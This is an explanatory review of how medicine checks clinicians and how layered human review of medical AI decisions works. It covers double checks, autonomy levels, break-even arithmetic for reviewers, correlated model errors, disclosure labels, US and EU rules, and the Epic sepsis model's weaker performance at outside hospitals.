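# Layered human review and verification of medical AI decisions

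## How medicine checks its clinicians, and where AI decisions enter care

Layered review of medical AI means passing a decision that an AI system has made or proposed through several separate checks, or layers, before or after it reaches a patient. A person or another program can do each check. AI systems now read scans, draft treatment plans, take patients' histories and, in one US state, recommend prescription renewals. Someone has to decide which checks these decisions go through and what each check is for.

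Medicine has checked its own doctors and nurses for more than a century. The checks start before clinicians see their first patient and extend to meetings that review cases after something has gone wrong. Many proposals for AI borrow from these checks, but nobody has shown how well several of the original checks work.

### The checks on human clinicians

Licensing and hospital credentialing assess the doctor rather than individual decisions, so neither can establish whether the doctor will treat a particular future patient correctly. A licensing authority, such as a state medical board in the United States, examines a doctor's degree, training and examination results, and can refuse, restrict or revoke the right to practise. Each hospital then conducts its own credentialing. It verifies the doctor's documents, reviews past discipline and malpractice claims, and grants privileges for particular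 kinds of work. A surgeon may, for example, have privileges for gallbladder surgery but not heart surgery.

Supervised practice checks clinical decisions more directly. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) examines the patient and proposes a plan, which a senior doctor, the attending physician, can change the same day. As the resident proves reliable, the attending steps back, first supervising by phone and later by reading the notes. It is not entirely clear how much close supervision helps. In a nine-month randomised trial at a large academic medical centre, 22 attending physicians spent part of the time joining residents' rounds on patients already in the hospital, and for the rest they simply remained available. The closer supervision did not significantly reduce medical errors.

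When a doctor prescribes a drug, the order goes to a pharmacist, who compares it with the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function. The pharmacist can hold the order and phone the prescriber. This is prior approval, meaning review that must finish before the decision takes effect. If the pharmacist misses a problem, a nurse may notice it at the bedside, but no further check follows once the nurse gives the dose.

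Many hospitals require a double check of high-risk drugs such as opioids and chemotherapy. A second nurse verifies the patient, the drug and the dose, and can stop the first nurse from giving the drug. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without hearing the first nurse's. In a primed check, the first nurse states the answer, such as a dose of four milligrams, and the second nurse checks whether it is correct.

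The evidence that double checking reduces medication errors is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one recorded only whether nurses did the checks. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients. Adherence ranged from 52% to 97% of administrations in the studies that reported it.

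The good-quality study without a significant result was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. In the single-check group, 9% caught the wrong dose and 54% caught the wrong drug, compared with 33% and 100% in the double-check group. These differences are large, but the study was very small and the two groups handled different drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies are scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using the checks judiciously. That seems a fair reading of the review, which found too little evidence to establish a benefit but did not show that there was none.

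A much larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), later found that required double checks were rarely independent. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a paediatric hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

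Where the policy applied, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about a third in the odds to a rise of about a fifth. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. However, the checks that nurses chose to do without being required to (416 of 1,577 doses) were associated with fewer errors, with an odds ratio of 0.71. People may pay more attention to a check they have asked for, or careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes. An observational study cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

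The sample included only 36 independent checks, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether independent checking works. It measured how staff apply a double-checking rule in practice on a ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why double-checking rules are not fully followed, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse, and warns that a completed form does not prove an independent check took place.

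Double reading applies the same idea to images and tissue. Two readers judge the same case, and the second can change the report. Radiologists do this with scans and pathologists with slides, but the figures here cover only scans. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies outside routine screening and found disagreement rates from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate comes from a study in which specialists reread 1,081 emergency head scans, and the highest from one in which radiologists at a children's hospital reread 773 cases referred from elsewhere.

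A disagreement between readers does not show who was right or whether it made any difference to the patient. At the children's hospital, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of the cases with a known final diagnosis. In a study of 512 trauma scans, second readers disagreed with something in 30% of the reports, but patient care changed in only 2.3%. Extra readers can also cause more false alarms. In one set of 100 chest X-rays, an independent second reading raised the share of lung cancers found from 33% to 46%, but the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 92% to 87%. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* similarly found that a second reader increased both detected cancers and recalls in the Dutch breast screening programme it examined.

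Peer review is a form of retrospective review, in which colleagues re-examine a sample of a clinician's cases after the decisions have taken effect. They can still correct a report, recommend training or, in bad cases, put the clinician's privileges in question. Geijer and Geijer include a programme in which groups of radiologists reviewed 11,222 examinations and disagreed with 2.7% of the reports. Such low figures are hard to interpret. In another study they include, neuroradiologists found significant discrepancies in only 2% of 1,000 cases, but all the readers worked at the same institution and may well have had the same habits.

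The last check is the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting at which a department discusses complications and deaths. The meeting can change procedures and teach those who attend, though it cannot help the patient under discussion. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, trace it to the early twentieth century and find no definitive evidence that it achieves its aims, partly because complication rates change for many other reasons. A few individual hospitals reported fewer ventilator infections or cardiac arrests, according to *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, but other studies found no improvement.

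Case selection is also a weakness, because meetings about bad outcomes miss wrong decisions that happened to end well. De Vos and colleagues' surgical department in Leiden now reviews every patient discharged in the past week, including those who did well.

### Barriers with holes

The usual argument for keeping many layers of checks, even though each misses some errors, comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000). The psychologist James Reason compared the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. A single hole rarely causes harm, but harm follows when the holes in many slices line up and a hazard passes through them all.

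Reason gave two sources for the holes. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the patient, such as a nurse who misreads a label. Latent conditions are older decisions by designers and managers, such as a staffing plan that leaves no second nurse on the night shift, and they can go unnoticed for years. He thought hospitals put too much effort into blaming individuals and too little into these conditions, which they can find and fix before an accident.

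Whether more slices make care safer depends on where the holes are. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper that questions the metaphor, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, but Reason also wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. Several layers can therefore miss an error for the same reason, and another layer of the same kind may do very little to catch such a shared error. The primed double check can produce shared errors because the second nurse starts from the first nurse's answer.

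### What AI does in care today

AI systems play different roles in care. Some calculate a risk score from the patient's record. For example, the Epic Sepsis Model, from the record-software company Epic, estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Other systems report a finding from an image. LumineticsCore examines photographs of a diabetic patient's retina in a primary care office and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without an eye doctor reading the photographs first.

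Language models can draft a whole plan. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of a request to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. The system must work out which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to read the results. If it stops there, the plan is a document that takes effect only when a clinician acts on it.

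An agent also takes steps in other software. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, describes an Epic tool that searches the record on its own and pre-fills order sets. It also describes agents that file insurance determinations with payers without anyone prompting them, and inbox tools that in some configurations send the reply to the patient.

Agents with that much freedom still seem to be uncommon in clinical decisions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) sorted 557 healthcare "skills", packages that equip an agent for a particular task, by autonomy and clinical impact. The largest group, 244, was at the middle of five autonomy levels, where an agent completes a bounded digital job such as writing a summary. Only 13 were at the top two levels and produced output that drives clinical decisions. This count of available skills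 does not show how often they are used on patients. In *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with few prospective studies in routine care.

### Five levels of autonomy

How much checking an AI system needs depends more on who carries out the decision than on the type of system (a score, a reader, or an agent). *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) presents a five-level scale based on who carries out the decision. The table adds an example for each level, using the same task of adjusting a patient's dose of a blood thinner.

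| Level | Name | The same task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays recent clotting results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose, and a clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and a clinician authorises it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It changes the dose itself, within fixed limits |
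| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages doses and tests over months and adapts its approach |

The action-enablement boundary, one of the two that matter most, lies between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare orders that the software can execute. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation for each case before such an order goes out. The clinician formally decides at both levels, but at A1 composes the order and at A2 decides whether to object to one already prepared. At A2 the clinician is therefore in roughly the position of the nurse doing a primed check.

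The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving the particular case, so the only remaining checks are limits set in advance and review afterward. A wrong dose may then reach the patient before any person has seen it.

A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same model can be at A1 in one clinic and A3 in another. This makes the scale more useful than the three-level one in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which jumps directly from an agent whose output a clinician reviews before acting to one that runs whole workflows with minimal oversight, and has no obvious place for a program that acts alone on one narrow task. Liu and Liu's scale is a proposal, and they say it still needs independent evaluation to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They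 also don't treat A4 as a goal, since A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

They also propose a written "automation scope of practice" for each system, recording what it may do and under which conditions. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* uses the same term for a four-tier scheme that leaves the tier for the most serious judgements entirely to physicians. The phrase comes from the rules for human professions, and the written record resembles a surgeon's list of privileges.

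### Where the comparison with a clinician breaks down

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms that doctor's patients, and the colleague across the corridor probably does not have the same belief. Copies of one model do. If a model misjudges a certain kind of patient, it does so at every hospital that runs it, on the same day, and asking a second copy for its opinion will not help much. Human errors cluster too, as Reason observed, but no group of clinicians is as alike as a thousand installations of the same software. (The repair can travel just as fast, which is more than anyone can say for retraining doctors.)

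Good performance at one hospital is also weaker evidence of good performance elsewhere for a model than for a clinician. A radiologist who changes jobs needs a few weeks to learn the new software but can still recognize pneumonia. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts an example from the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, in which a program that detected pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to pick up features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease.

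Credentialing and supervised practice assume that a clinician who has earned trust stays more or less the same from one month to the next. But a developer can replace a model overnight under the same product name, and the old version's record then describes a model that no longer makes the decisions. Dinc and Ardic warn that continuous adaptation without oversight makes results harder to reproduce and accountability harder to trace. They want changes tied to update policies fixed in advance, a kind of rule that medicine doesn't have for doctors because it never needed one.

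Finally, a model has no licence to lose. Several of the checks on clinicians work partly because they can damage a career, or because explaining a death to colleagues is uncomfortable. Neither pressure affects software. The American Medical Association has begun to raise the question of licensure for AI, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. For now, a hospital that loses confidence in a system can restrict it or switch it off, and any penalty has to fall on the people and companies that built it, bought it or signed its orders.

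## When another check reduces errors and when it adds them

A reviewer can correct an AI's mistake but can also change a correct decision to a wrong one. Whether the review reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes.

### One reviewer

Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of its decisions that are wrong. The reviewer's catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false overturn rate, f, is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer changes for the worse. The decisions still wrong after review are the errors the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

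error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors (c) and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions (f). If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 300 of them but wrongly changes 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which leaves 390 errors and lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but wrongly changes 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. This leaves 238 errors and raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%.

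Review lowers the error rate only if corrections outnumber spoiled decisions, or ec > (1 − e)f. This rearranges to e > f/(c + f), so the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. To improve on the AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer with the same catch rate would have to spoil fewer than about six correct decisions in a thousand.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting for language models that revise answers. In one test, a small model, Llama 3.2, solved 500 arithmetic problems again after reading worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It corrected 32 wrong answers but made 114 right ones wrong, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles swapped, Mistral corrected 263 answers and made 10 right ones wrong. Mistral had started at 35% accuracy, so it had far more wrong answers to correct. Reitich also found that reordering the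 candidate answers shown to a model changed both rates. So c and f describe one reviewer doing one task on one kind of case, and a hospital can't safely assume that values measured on one system apply to another.

*EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates, though in education. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had changed the outcome, the break-even error rate would have been about 19%, and review would have made any system with a lower error rate less accurate. But the experts seldom acted on what they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The catch rate in the formula counts only corrections, so an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct still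 counts as missed.

The analysis so far counts a fatal overdose and a needless blood test as one error each. If correcting an average AI error prevents w times as much harm as an average false overturn causes, the break-even point becomes f/(wc + f). When w is 10, the break-even point drops to about 0.3%, so reviewing the AI that errs in 1% of cases becomes worthwhile. Big errors may also be easier to catch. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors that were two points off on the rating scale and 55% of those four points off. But w can be below one, for instance when the typical false overturn is a clinician dismissing a correct cancer alert.

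### Pairs compared with the better partner

Experiments on people working with AI fit this arithmetic fairly well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Human-AI pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis found similar differences (0.64 better and 0.23 worse) in almost entirely different studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

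The effect of adding a human check depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, pairs gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even formula, since a stronger AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to wrongly change.

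These averages are a weak guide to any particular clinic. The experiments come from many fields, and their results vary widely. The comparison with the better partner uses only 54 of them, and in many the person and the AI did the task together rather than one reviewing the other's work. The clinical evidence is similar but more limited. A review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. Their pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy favoured clinicians with a language model by a ratio of 1.59, but it came from two studies, and its confidence interval of 0.08 to 32.74 is too wide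 to show whether the model improved or reduced accuracy.

### A second layer, and the errors that layers share

If reviewers never overturn correct decisions, a check that catches 60% of errors lets 40% through. If a second check catches 60% of the remaining errors, 16% of the original errors (0.4 × 0.4) survive both checks, and a 5% error rate falls to 0.8%.

The multiplication is valid only if an error that got past the first reviewer is no harder for the second. Shared errors break that condition. Let s be their proportion among the AI's errors. They survive any number of checks, while each of the other errors has a (1 − c)² chance of surviving two:

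residual error rate = e[s + (1 − s)(1 − c)²]

With s at 30%, this gives 5% × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.16), or about 2.1%, which is more than twice the 0.8% that independent checks would achieve. A third or a tenth layer of the same kind could never bring it below es, here 1.5%. (The 60% in this formula applies only to errors that are open to being caught. If a hospital measures a 60% catch rate across all errors and 30% are shared, the first check leaves 2% and the second brings that down only to about 1.6%.)

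False overturns also limit how far repeated review can reduce errors. If a second reviewer, who also catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, checks the first reviewer's output, the error rate falls from 3.9% to 3.5%. Further reviewers bring it closer to the break-even point of 3.2%. If the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same reviewers would raise the error rate towards 3.2%.

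Missing information is probably the simplest cause of shared errors. If nobody recorded a patient's penicillin allergy, the AI, the pharmacist and a supervising program can all read the same record and approve the penicillin. Errors can also be shared when the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's answer, as in the primed double check. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women in English breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and can recall the woman for more tests. When the first reader chose recall at a woman's first screen, the second reader did the same 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. The difference is modest, and the screening centres that hid the first decision may have differed in other ways.

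Language models share errors much more. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors. A hospital that uses the most accurate model available to check another very accurate model may therefore be choosing one of the least independent checkers.

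A person and a model seem to fail on different cases more often than two people or two models do. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study, based on written cases rather than real patients, in which mixed groups of clinicians and models made more reliable diagnoses than groups of only clinicians or only models. The mixed groups did better because one side could make up for the other's mistakes.

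### Rare errors and busy reviewers

So far c has been a fixed number, but people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists at a large academic hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

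Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, and a radiologist who knows a session is a test may look harder. But laboratory searches show a similar effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of half.

A person reviewing a reliable AI is looking for rare errors, so the catch rate c may well fall as the AI improves. This is an inference from experiments on rare cancers and other rare targets, and the drop could be larger or smaller for rare AI errors. People who expect to find nothing also raise fewer false alarms, which partly offsets the drop. Evans and colleagues recorded false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. If rarity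 cut the illustrative reviewer's catch rate to 40% and the false overturn rate to 1%, review would still raise the error rate of an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases to 1.6%.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily help, because the rarity of a condition biases them all towards missing it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' judgements of blood-cell images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and majority votes missed even more as the number of voters grew from one to seven, because voting amplifies a mistake that most voters make. On a medical image-labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed practice images with feedback into the work. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the practice images from 20% to 50% reduced misses among the real images,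 where the share stayed at 20%. Other remedies have mostly had disappointing results, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

A heavier workload should also lower the catch rate. A reviewer with a fixed shift and a growing queue has less time for each case, and the steps that expose an error, such as opening the full record or recalculating a dose, take time. Approving takes one click, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, probably makes approval easier still. But the direct evidence on overload is thin. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the capacity for oversight depends on reviewers' workload, and cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target,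 one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much review a system will need.

Repetition alone may harm accuracy less than expected. NIHR Evidence, which summarises British health research, reports that mammogram readers did not get worse over a batch of about 40. As they went on, they recalled fewer women and found just as many cancers. But these were trained specialists reading a batch of ordinary length, so the result is weak evidence about a doctor approving several hundred AI messages between appointments.

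### Two readers and three decision rules

A system with two reviewers needs a rule for when they disagree. One rule lets either reviewer overturn the AI. Another requires both to agree before the AI is overturned. Under arbitration, a third reviewer settles disagreements. The table gives illustrative results for reviewers who err independently, each with a 60% catch rate and a 2% false overturn rate.

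| Who can overturn the AI | AI errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Final error rate if the AI starts at 5% | Final error rate if the AI starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| Either of two | 84% | 4% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Both of two, in agreement | 36% | 0.04% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Two, with a third settling disagreements | 65% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

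Letting either reviewer overturn the AI catches the most errors but gives the worst total, because it produces so many false overturns. It makes sense where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. Requiring both reviewers to agree almost eliminates false overturns but lets nearly two-thirds of the AI's errors through. Arbitration does best here, and when the AI's initial error rate is 5%, the third reader sees only about 6% of cases. But a third reader who tends to miss the same things as the first two would help much less than the table indicates.

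Breast screening shows the same trade-offs with real readers, although they are judging the mammogram directly and not an AI's decision. Where the English programme hid the first decision, the first reader recalled 5.09% of women and the second 4.73%, and they disagreed about 3.57%, according to Cooper and colleagues. Those figures imply that 6.7% of women would have gone for more tests if either reader could recall them, and 3.1% if both had to agree. After arbitration the actual figure was 3.96%. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.80% for the first reader alone, so arbitration found more cancers with fewer recalls. (Some centres also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, which accounts for part of the reduction.)

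In the Dutch programme, by contrast, either reader's decision to recall a woman was enough. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that the second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false positives among 99,013 women, or between six and seven false positives for each extra cancer. Whether the extra cancers justify the false positives depends partly on what kind of cancers they are. In English data reported by Diagnostic Imaging, the second reader alone found 627 of 7,055 cancers, and these tended to be smaller and of lower grade than the rest.

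### What a clean record proves

A hospital needs to know an AI's error rate to compare it with the break-even point, and a run of cases without an error can easily look more reassuring than it is. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons in particular. After 250 reviewed cases without an error, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free cases. A single error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

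The rule holds only if the reviewed cases resemble future ones, so 250 routine renewals for healthy adults give very little information about the error rate for patients with kidney failure. The reviewer must also be able to recognise every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, finding none in 250 cases is equivalent to finding none in about 150 fully checked cases, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.2% to 2%.

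## Telling clinicians and patients what a system is known to get wrong

A known-limit disclosure states where, for whom and how badly a system is known to fail. It probably takes less work than any other layer of review, since it needs no extra reader, but it reduces errors only if it changes what a reviewer does. For instance, it might prompt a nurse to recheck a patient who has a reassuring score but belongs to a group the system handles badly.

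### What a usable disclosure contains

Developers and clinicians tend to want different things from a disclosure. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance metrics, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing work.

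Staff at Singapore General Hospital had a similar complaint about CARES-ML, which the hospital has used routinely since 2023 to predict a surgical patient's risk of dying within 30 days or spending more than a day in intensive care. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai and Lum, 2026) reports 27 interviews in which nurses and clinicians described opaque inputs and unclear directives, and saw using the score as more of a procedure than a part of care. Interviews like these can't show whether giving clinicians what they think they lack would improve their decisions.

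A disclosure should therefore pair every limit with an instruction. The example below uses a fictional sepsis score and hospital group.

| Item | What is known | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 2.3, installed 4 May 2026. Figures come from 18,000 admissions here, June to September 2026 | Disregard these figures after any update until new ones appear |
| Task and patients | Estimates the chance of sepsis within 12 hours in adults on general wards | Use it to decide whom to see sooner, never to rule sepsis out |
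| Excluded cases | Children, pregnant patients, intensive care, anyone without a blood count | The software hides the score. Assess the patient without it |
| Overall performance | Flags 60% of patients who develop sepsis. One flagged patient in five has it | Examine flagged patients within 30 minutes |
| Weak subgroup | Patients on chemotherapy: flagged 34 of 90 sepsis cases (38%) | Follow the fever protocol whatever the score |
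| Weak site | Northside Hospital: one flagged patient in nine has sepsis | Examine as usual, but expect more false alarms |
| Known failure: score too low | Steroids can suppress fever, and beta blockers can slow the heart | Do not take a low score as reassurance. Check blood pressure, breathing and lactate |
| Known failure: score too high | Inflammation in the first day after surgery resembles infection | Look for a source of infection before attributing the score to sepsis |

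The counts matter as much as the percentages. With 34 of 90 cases flagged, the true rate for chemotherapy patients could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 48%, so the weakness is almost certainly real but its size is uncertain. The software enforces the row on excluded cases, whereas the other rows rely on people remembering a label. All the rows describe groups of patients and don't estimate how uncertain the system is about any one patient.

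Whether review is worth doing can depend on knowing which patients the AI gets wrong most often. Suppose an AI is wrong in 3% of cases, and the illustrative reviewer from the previous section corrects 60% of its errors but makes 2% of its correct decisions wrong. Reviewing every case raises the error rate slightly, to 3.1%. But suppose the AI is wrong in 12% of cases for one-tenth of patients and in 2% for everyone else. A reviewer who knows this and checks only that tenth lowers the overall error rate to about 2.5%.

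### What the rules require

The most detailed American disclosure requirement is about to end. Under HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users since January 2025. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. ONC promoted the list at first, and its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their leadership and developers to show them the source attributes.

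In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop the requirement. The law firm Reed Smith noted that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC finalised the rule on 26 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the final rule is much milder overall than the proposal, cutting 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. It still completely removes the AI provisions on source attributes and on the developer's duty to manage the risks of its predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

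ONC's stated reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. However, the FDA reviews only software that counts as a medical device. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside that review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum standard for them.

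The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that labelling for software that is a medical device describe its intended use, development and test data, performance and known limitations. It includes a sample model card, which is a short, structured summary of this information. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that also covers when and where users should get such information. Neither document binds developers as a regulation would.

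Article 13 of the EU AI Act does legally require the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must give the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the human oversight measures and any changes the provider has planned. These requirements are fairly close to the table above, but Article 13 doesn't require a separate instruction for each limit.

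The dates when the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems become fully enforceable have moved. The paper *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set that date for systems on its list of high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. For most diagnostic software, the relevant date is August 2028.

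Voluntary cards are older than any of these rules. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Sendak and colleagues adapted it for hospitals in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020), adding directions for use and warnings like those on a drug label. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, now publishes its own template. Developers can omit anything from a voluntary card, including a system's worst results.

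### The Epic sepsis model

Even a complete card can include figures that don't hold at the hospital using the model. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

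In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations (summarised in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

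Later tests elsewhere mostly agreed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* covers 22 studies of several Epic models. Its pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in the studies cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, which means no single figure could have described its accuracy at every hospital.

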